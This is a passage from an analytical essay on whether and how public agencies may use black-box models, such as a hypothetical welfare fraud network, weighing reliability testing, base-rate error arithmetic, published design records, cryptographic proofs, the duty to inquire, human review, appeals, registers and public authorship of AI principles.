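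Neither jury considered a welfare scenario. A welfare fraud model has more in common with the criminal justice scenario than with the medical ones, since its data come from past suspicions and the person it flags may need to defend herself. Jurors would probably want explanations there too, but this is uncertain because the two cities voted so differently on recruitment. Coventry gave 14 of its 18 votes to the middle system, while Manchester divided its votes equally among all three.

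### What a rejected claimant might do

Vignette experiments are good at isolating causes. When thousands of people read versions of a short story that differ in one detail, a difference in ratings between the versions almost certainly comes from that detail. But participants react within minutes to something that has no consequences for them. Citizens' juries give people time to learn and change their minds, so they are a better guide to what the public would support on reflection. However, 36 people are too few for precise estimates, and the organisers' choice of witnesses and options can influence the result.

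Neither method measures what a claimant does when her payments stop. Unlike John Smith's readers, she isn't told that the algorithm is highly accurate, and she may not even know that an algorithm was used. Having something at stake may also change her view. The German data offer slight evidence of this: parents rated the daycare refusal as less fair than other people did, but their ratings did not differ significantly in the refugee and student cases.

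A person who does not appeal a decision may think it was fair, but she may also not know that she can appeal, or lack the energy to try. National averages are also a poor guide to the views of the people a system affects most. In the 2026 experiments, a human reviewer satisfied White participants more fully than Black liberals, and an agency that looked only at the average would miss that difference.

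### Acceptance and the right to decide

Even with better data on claimants, the agency might have no right to use the network. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that many writers on automated decisions confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. One of their examples is the technology scholar danah boyd, who wrote that the legitimacy of data comes from a shared belief that the data are sound. Stone and Mittelstadt object that a person who calls police face recognition illegitimate means that the police have no right to use it, and she could be correct even if most people disagreed.

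Beliefs about legitimacy are often accurate, but they can be badly wrong. Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until the public learned of their misconduct. Stone and Mittelstadt think that automated systems make such mistakes more likely because people stop questioning what they deal with every day, computers seem objective, and companies often keep their systems secret. The experiments give two more reasons, since a cursory review and a sentence with no content both made decisions seem fairer.

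The accusation does not apply to all the empirical research. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia say that people might believe a robot judge is fair when it is not, and they warn of "faux explanations" that placate people without being true. They study perceptions partly because people are more likely to obey the law if they think it is fair. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that public opinion matters in this practical way. It can also force organisations to change, as when campaigns against sweatshop labour put pressure on Nike and Apple.

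Stone and Mittelstadt also object to treating accuracy, fairness or efficiency as proof of legitimacy. These qualities show how well someone uses power, but not whether they should have it. In their view, judges' use of COMPAS gave a private company influence over people's liberty that had previously belonged to the state. Consent is unlikely to justify such power, because people can neither understand the system nor refuse it. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation instead.

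The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that AI creates no new need for justification when it does not extend the coercive power an institution already has. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that automation can change who holds the power or what kind of power it is. Little has changed at the welfare agency if its officials choose what the network predicts and set its threshold, and the flags only lead them to files they could already open. But if a supplier makes those choices, or the agency starts scoring people it previously had no grounds to examine, the existing statute may not authorise the system, even if people think it is fair.

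## What would have to be in place before a black-box model could support a public decision?

The duty to give reasons makes officials look at the evidence, gives people something to respond to, shows them respect, and lets courts and the public check how an agency uses its power. A model's score of 0.83 serves none of these purposes. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed substitutes, such as testing the model, publishing the choices behind it or offering a fresh decision on request. Each would replace a different function of reasons, and several would do very little for the individual claimant.

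### Reliability in place of explanation

A reason helps to show that a decision is probably right. The philosopher Juan Durán thinks a good track record can show this too. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed a view called computational reliabilism for computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. On this view, people may believe a result from a process that is usually right even if they cannot say how the process works, just as most people trust their eyesight.

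Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Its makers can check that the code does what it should and that the results match the world. They can test whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions. They can also look at the method's past successes and failures, and ask experts. *Beyond transparency* extends this view to machine learning. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), reliability in the later version is judged by technical robustness, a link with scientific theory or expert assessment, and acceptance by the relevant communities.

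The welfare agency could test its network to get the first kind of evidence. It has little of the second, because no established theory connects a claimant's 300 entries with fraud. The third is risky to rely on, since British courts accepted records from the Post Office's faulty Horizon system for years.

In 2021 Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma applied the view to medical AI. They argued that a doctor may believe the output of a reliable black box, but that this belief alone does not justify acting on it. For example, a patient may not want an operation even if there is a sound prediction that it will succeed. Similarly, a sound prediction that a claim is incorrect does not establish that the agency may suspend the payments, which depends only on the statute and the facts.

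Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, also favor reliability, but for a different reason. They think methods such as LIME and SHAP cannot deliver what lawmakers want. They share the worry that such explanations conflict with one another and may not reflect what drove the output, and add that this makes them a poor basis for praise or blame. They prefer interpretable models where these work well. Where a simple model would be less accurate, they want regulators to acknowledge that trade-off openly rather than demand explanations that hide it.

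If an agency chooses the complex model, it has to give people another reason to trust it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) uses the example of paracetamol, which doctors have used for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. People trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Governments already accept some black-box models on similar grounds. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI.

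Benefit agencies rarely face a regulator of that kind, although auditors have begun to do some of a regulator's work. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using and found that six failed its basic requirements. Auditors can also go beyond paperwork and run the model on cases they choose. Neither the agency nor its supplier should choose the cases, because both want a good result.

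### What a flag is worth

Suppose independent testers report that a fraud model flags 90 percent of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and passes 95 percent of honest ones (its specificity). The agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1 percent are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

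Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are right, or about 15 percent. In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of claims that are fraudulent,

share of flags that are right = sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

As in the screening of air passengers, the figure is low because honest people far outnumber offenders.

A supplier could report a much better figure for the same model without lying. If it tested the model on 1,000 past investigations, half of which had found fraud, the model would flag 450 fraudulent claims and 25 honest ones, so about 95 percent of its flags would be right. The agency therefore needs results for ordinary claims, in which fraud is as rare as it will be in actual use.

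A fraud flag that is right 15 percent of the time can justify a closer look. An official who picked claims at random would find one fraud in a hundred, so the model helps her find about 15 times as many for the same number of claims checked. If she only compares account numbers in files the agency already holds, honest claimants lose little. Home visits are harder to defend, because investigators would visit more than five honest households for every dishonest one.

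The same flag cannot justify a penalty, since 85 percent of the people penalised would be innocent. For 95 percent of its flags to be correct without missing more fraud, the model could wrongly flag only about 47 of the 99,000 honest claims, a specificity of 99.95 percent. Even then, the agency would have to establish what each claimant did. Suspending payments during an investigation is close to a penalty for someone with no savings.

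An independent second review greatly improves these odds. Suppose an investigator reviews every flagged file with the same sensitivity and specificity as the model, but her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. She would confirm the flag on 810 fraudulent claims and about 248 honest ones, so about 77 percent of the confirmed flags would be correct. If she always agreed with the model, the figure would stay at 15 percent.

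Averages can also hide differences in error rates between groups. Suppose a fifth of the honest claimants are migrants. The model could wrongly flag 12 percent of them and 3.25 percent of the other honest claimants, and its overall specificity would still be 95 percent. Migrants would then receive nearly half of the mistaken flags. Reliabilism does not by itself resolve this problem, because a process can be reliable overall and unreliable for one group. The testers have to decide which groups to examine, and a claimant with very unusual circumstances may not belong to any group large enough to test.

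### Explaining the design

Even a very reliable model leaves the public and the courts asking what the agency is trying to do with it. Strandburg argues that agencies can answer much of this question, because most of the choices behind a black-box model are as easy to explain as an ordinary rule. She compares building a model to rulemaking. When an American federal agency makes a rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites comments, answers the main criticisms and keeps a record that a court can examine. She would ask the same of an agency that adopts a model. For the welfare network, the published rule would state:

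- which part of the work the network takes over (choosing claims to check) and which part stays with officials
- what the network is supposed to assess, namely whether a claim is likely to be incorrect
- the outcome that stands in for this in the data, which is what past investigators found
- the 300 entries the network uses
- how an investigator should combine the score with the rest of the file.

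The supporting record would describe the source and make-up of the training data, as well as the tests and their results. Strandburg would normally keep the training data itself confidential to protect privacy, but she would not let a supplier use trade secrecy to withhold anything in the record.

A claimants' group could use this information to object, for example, that past investigators treated honest mistakes and deliberate fraud alike, or that one of the 300 entries should not be used in a welfare decision. The prospect of such criticism should also make the developers more careful. That effect weakens when an agency buys a finished product under a confidentiality agreement, as many do.

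Strandburg herself raises the best objection, which is that nobody can read a network's weights and imagine cases in which it would go wrong, as people can with an ordinary rule. She cites a medical team that trained a network to judge which pneumonia patients were at high risk. The network did very well in tests. But a simpler, readable model that the team built from the same data rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well only because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. The network had presumably learned the same dangerous pattern, and it might have learned others that the readable model did not reveal.

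Something similar could happen at the welfare agency. If caseworkers had helped people with complicated incomes fill in their forms, those people's past claims would contain few errors. The network would learn to treat complicated incomes as safe, and would keep doing so after the agency cut the help. Strandburg thinks the public should decide whether such risks are worth taking. She opposes a general ban on black-box models, but warns officials that citizens may reject a particular use no matter how well the model performs in tests.

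Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, goes further and denies that any system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody decided that it was fit for its purpose and had, or should have had, grounds for that decision. Outsiders can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they know the system meets its goals. He recommends borrowing the "assurance case" from safety-critical engineering, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. He also wants outsiders to measure results. His example is the news organisation ProPublica's study of COMPAS, which found that the tool wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees.

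Some of this is already law. The GDPR, for example, requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk data processing before they begin. If opacity is a choice, as Kroll argues, the agency also has the harder task of defending that choice. It can hardly do so without showing what it would have lost by using a readable model.

### Proving that the agency followed its own procedure

Kroll adds that agencies should be able to show affected people that a system followed its specification. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), he and several colleagues described how agencies could use cryptography to do this without revealing the model.

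1. Before it scores any claims, the agency publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the network's weights and a secret random number. If it later changed the weights, they would no longer match the code.
2. When it scores a claim, software produces a "zero-knowledge proof". This is a piece of data showing that the committed weights turn the claimant's 300 entries into 0.83, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.
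3. The claimant's adviser runs a public program that accepts or rejects the proof.

She would then know that the agency had used the same network for her as for everyone else, and the network would stay secret, so dishonest claimants could not study it. Producing such proofs takes far more computing than running the network, but the amount needed has fallen. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported proving the output of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The welfare network is much smaller, with 2.3 million parameters. No benefits agency is known to issue such proofs.

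A proof that an agency followed its procedure doesn't show that the procedure was sound. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied its averaging formula as designed, so a proof attached to each false debt would have passed every check. A proof also doesn't verify the data the agency enters, so a mistyped account number would go unnoticed. It does protect the claimant against favouritism and secret changes to the model, which are real dangers but probably not the most common ones in a fraud programme.

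### Justifying the outcome

Babic and colleagues think people affected by a model are owed a justification for its results. They separate motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act, much as a decision's cause differs from its justification. Explanation methods are meant to provide something like a motivating reason for a machine's output and usually fail, but people can give normative reasons without looking inside the machine.

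Babic and colleagues' main example is a model that ranks patients waiting for a kidney. A patient called Tom asks why he is so far down the queue. They would answer him with moral considerations, such as how badly each patient needs the organ, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would bring. They might also hold that race must never count, whatever the consequences. They then imagine a queue of 100 in which 50 older white patients in poor health take the first 50 places and 50 young, healthy Black patients take the rest. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. That result seems very hard to justify, although a genuinely random draw might be a defence in some emergencies. They do not decide whether a justification should rest on the process, the outcome or both.

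The welfare agency would have to justify how it distributes 4,950 mistaken flags. If migrants received nearly half of them, it would not be enough to say that the network had found a pattern. The agency would need to show that the checks were light and useful, and that no other threshold or model would spread the burden more fairly. Babic and colleagues argue that people should do this reasoning, because facts about what a model does cannot settle which values to put first.

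They compare justification to an appeal against a judge's ruling, but accept that evidence of a bribe would matter in an appeal. This creates a difficulty for the proposal, because equality law treats a claimant's ethnic origin in much the same way. An agency that cannot see what raised a score therefore has to test for unlawful influences as well as write a persuasive defence. The kidney example is also easier than welfare fraud, because doctors can measure how ill Tom is before they rank him, whereas the agency does not yet know who has cheated.

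The United States comes close to this kind of public justification when it allocates donated lungs. Since 2023, the national transplant network has ranked patients with a score that combines medical urgency, expected survival and other factors, using weights it published and opened to comment. But the score is a readable formula, so this example does not show that the approach would work for a black-box model.

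### An official who has to inquire

Reasons also tie a decision to someone who must answer for it. English law already requires public decision-makers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves, and this rule could make someone answerable for decisions made with AI. The House of Lords applied it in 1976, in a dispute between the education minister and Tameside council. The newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, but the minister ordered it to go ahead with a plan to replace them. He doubted that it could select pupils in time, because teachers were refusing to help. The judges ruled against him because he had not found out whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers.

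Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty to inquire covers officials who rely on a model's recommendation. On this view, they should check whether the model is suitable and reliable as well as examine the facts of the case, and they should inquire further the more they depend on the model. The argument matters most where an official is meaningfully involved, because the safeguards in the UK's Article 22C do not apply there. Before suspending the claimant's payments, the official would have to compare the account numbers and find out how often the network's flags are right. If 15 percent were right, or if nobody knew the rate, a court might well find that a suspension based mainly on the flag was irrational.

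The duty demands little, because an agency decides for itself how much to investigate and courts step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is sufficient for AI and suggests closer review when fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing test can become stricter by itself, because a model's reliability may be central to whether a decision based on it is rational.

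Claimants sometimes win on this ground. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* lists successes in planning, homelessness, asylum housing and tax. Kumar-Banerjee (2026) writes in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* that a recent case suggests a heavier duty in some decisions to detain migrants.

The duty to consider equality may also require public bodies to collect data. *When Are Public Bodies Legally Required to Proactively Collect Data?* (Somers-Joce and Tomlinson, 2025) describes a case in which a court ordered the Home Office to collect and monitor statistics on how it housed pregnant women and new mothers seeking asylum. A similar order against the welfare agency would produce error rates for each group, which an overall error rate does not show.

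*Bridges* (2020), a case about police use of face recognition in South Wales, is the nearest precedent for inquiring into a model itself. The Court of Appeal held that the police had breached their equality duty because they never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. Huq's wider argument dates from December 2026, so courts have had no time to respond to it.

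### How well do people oversee models?

A duty to inquire helps only if officials can reach their own view. Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in 2022 and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight they require. In earlier experiments, he and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. The participants did worse than the score alone and could not tell how accurate it was. They also responded to it differently depending on the defendant's race, tending to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

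Green thinks oversight rules can do harm, because they let an agency adopt a poor model and blame the official who signed the decision. Before an agency uses a model, he would require it to show that the model suits the decision and that officials can really oversee it, and then to submit this evidence to democratic review.

Evidence from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. A software fault gave staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, whereas Green's participants saw only short descriptions of strangers. Oversight probably works best when officials are experienced and have information the model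 lacks.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar position in September 2026. Crick (2026) reports in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee does not consider a person's mere presence meaningful involvement. The reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form a view that the system has not shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission to disagree, and enough time and practical power to do so.

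The agency can easily check whether officials have enough time to review claims independently. If each of the 5,850 flagged claims needs two hours of work, the agency needs 11,700 hours a year, or about seven full-time officials. A single official could not review them all independently. The agency could also test independence by giving officials the same files with high or low scores attached at random. If their decisions followed the scores, their reviews could not count as a second opinion.

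### A fresh decision on independent grounds

Claimants most need a way to get wrong decisions corrected. In 2023 Cohen, Babic and colleagues proposed that humans review medical AI decisions only on appeal, so that their effort goes to disputed cases. The French Constitutional Council has a comparable rule on appeals against fully automated decisions.

A new decision can succeed even if nobody explains the 0.83 score. A second official would receive the claimant's file without the score and would have to find a ground in the statute for suspending her payments. If she showed that she shared the account with her sister, and the rules allowed this, the payments would resume.

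England already has an example of this in housing, where an officer who reviews a homelessness decision must actively and independently reconsider the case. Local Government Lawyer's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law* warns that councils would undermine this safeguard if they left the substance of the review to AI. The review would add little if the second official were guided by the same network or by a language model's summary of the first decision.

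The main argument against relying on appeals is that most people who could appeal may never do so. If the agency suspended everyone the model flagged and a tenth of the 4,950 honest claimants among them appealed, 4,455 would not get a fresh decision. The agency could give everyone flagged an independent decision before it stopped any payments, though this would take more staff time. Even then, a second official who looks at one file cannot see whether the model flags migrants more often than others.

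### Registers and graded rules

People cannot challenge a model they have never heard of. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that gaps between regulators leave some without redress. Public registers are the usual remedy. UK government departments must now use a standard form to describe their algorithms. Yet according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, the public does not know the full extent of the digital tools at the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system.

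Outsiders have filled part of the gap. A presentation by barristers at Garden Court Chambers (2024) lists a "Common Risk Engine" that gives risk scores to some claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. The presentation's source was a register compiled by a charity, the Public Law Project. Official entries can also mislead. Amsterdam's still contained praise for a welfare model after the city had dropped it. Journalists and campaigners learn much more from a register than claimants do, because claimants would have to know to look for it.

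Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete a long questionnaire before it uses a system and to publish the result. The answers place the system on one of four levels, according to how serious and lasting its effects could be, and the department's duties increase with the level. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The original version also varied the duty to explain. General information on a website could be enough for systems at the lowest level, while an explanation had to accompany every refusal at the top levels.

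This approach allows lighter requirements for a closer look than for a penalty. A model that only chose files for a desk check might be assigned a low level, while one that led to suspensions would belong higher up. But departments fill in the questionnaire themselves and have an interest in a low result. At the higher levels, the directive also requires a meaningful explanation, which a deep network may be unable to support. A strict reading of this requirement would push departments towards interpretable models for their most serious decisions.

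### Public authorship of a model's principles

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks that models lack legitimacy partly because no political community has made them its own. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) starts from a method devised by the AI company Anthropic, which writes a "constitution" of principles and trains a language model to follow it, partly by having AI judge answers against the principles. Abiri welcomes the published principles but objects that a private company chose them.

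He would have each country write its own principles. The public would first learn about the technology and then propose ideas at hearings and assemblies. A smaller group would draft the text in private, and the public would approve or reject it, perhaps by referendum. An "AI court" would hear complaints that a model had broken the principles, and its rulings would guide the training of later models. Developers of the most powerful models would have to comply, and independent auditors could check that they did.

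Abiri calls this a thought experiment and accepts that it would do little to explain individual decisions. A language model that recommends suspensions can learn from written principles, but the welfare network cannot, because it learns only from 300 columns of numbers and past findings. A principle broad enough to win a referendum may also be too vague to determine whether a shared bank account should count against someone.

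A further problem with Abiri's aim is that, for him, sociological legitimacy depends on whether citizens believe the principles make decisions fairer, not on whether they do. Stone and Mittelstadt's distinction applies here, because citizens could hold that belief without it giving the agency any right to use the model.

No government has adopted such a constitution. The closest trial was in 2023, when Anthropic worked with a non-profit group to train a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. A legislature already has the power to take more modest steps for the welfare network. It could forbid certain inputs, decide how much worse it is to miss a fraud than to suspect an honest person, and cap the number of honest people the agency may flag each year.

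### Functions, substitutes and gaps

| What reasons do | Possible substitute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a decision is probably right | Independent tests on ordinary claims, with results for each group | A reliable flag does not establish what one claimant did |
| Make an official look at the evidence | A duty to inquire into the facts and the model, with time and power to disagree | Officials may follow the score anyway, and courts demand little inquiry |
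| Give the claimant something to answer | A fresh decision on stated grounds by someone who has not seen the score | People who do not know about the model, or do not appeal, gain nothing |
| Let a court check the decision against the law | A record of the design, proof that the agency followed it, and error rates for each group | Nobody can fully rule out an unlawful influence in a single case |
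| Show the public how the agency uses its power | Registers, published design choices, and limits set by a legislature | Nobody can read the learned rule and foresee where it will fail |
| Respect the person affected | A justification that an official writes and stands behind | The claimant still cannot learn why the model picked her |
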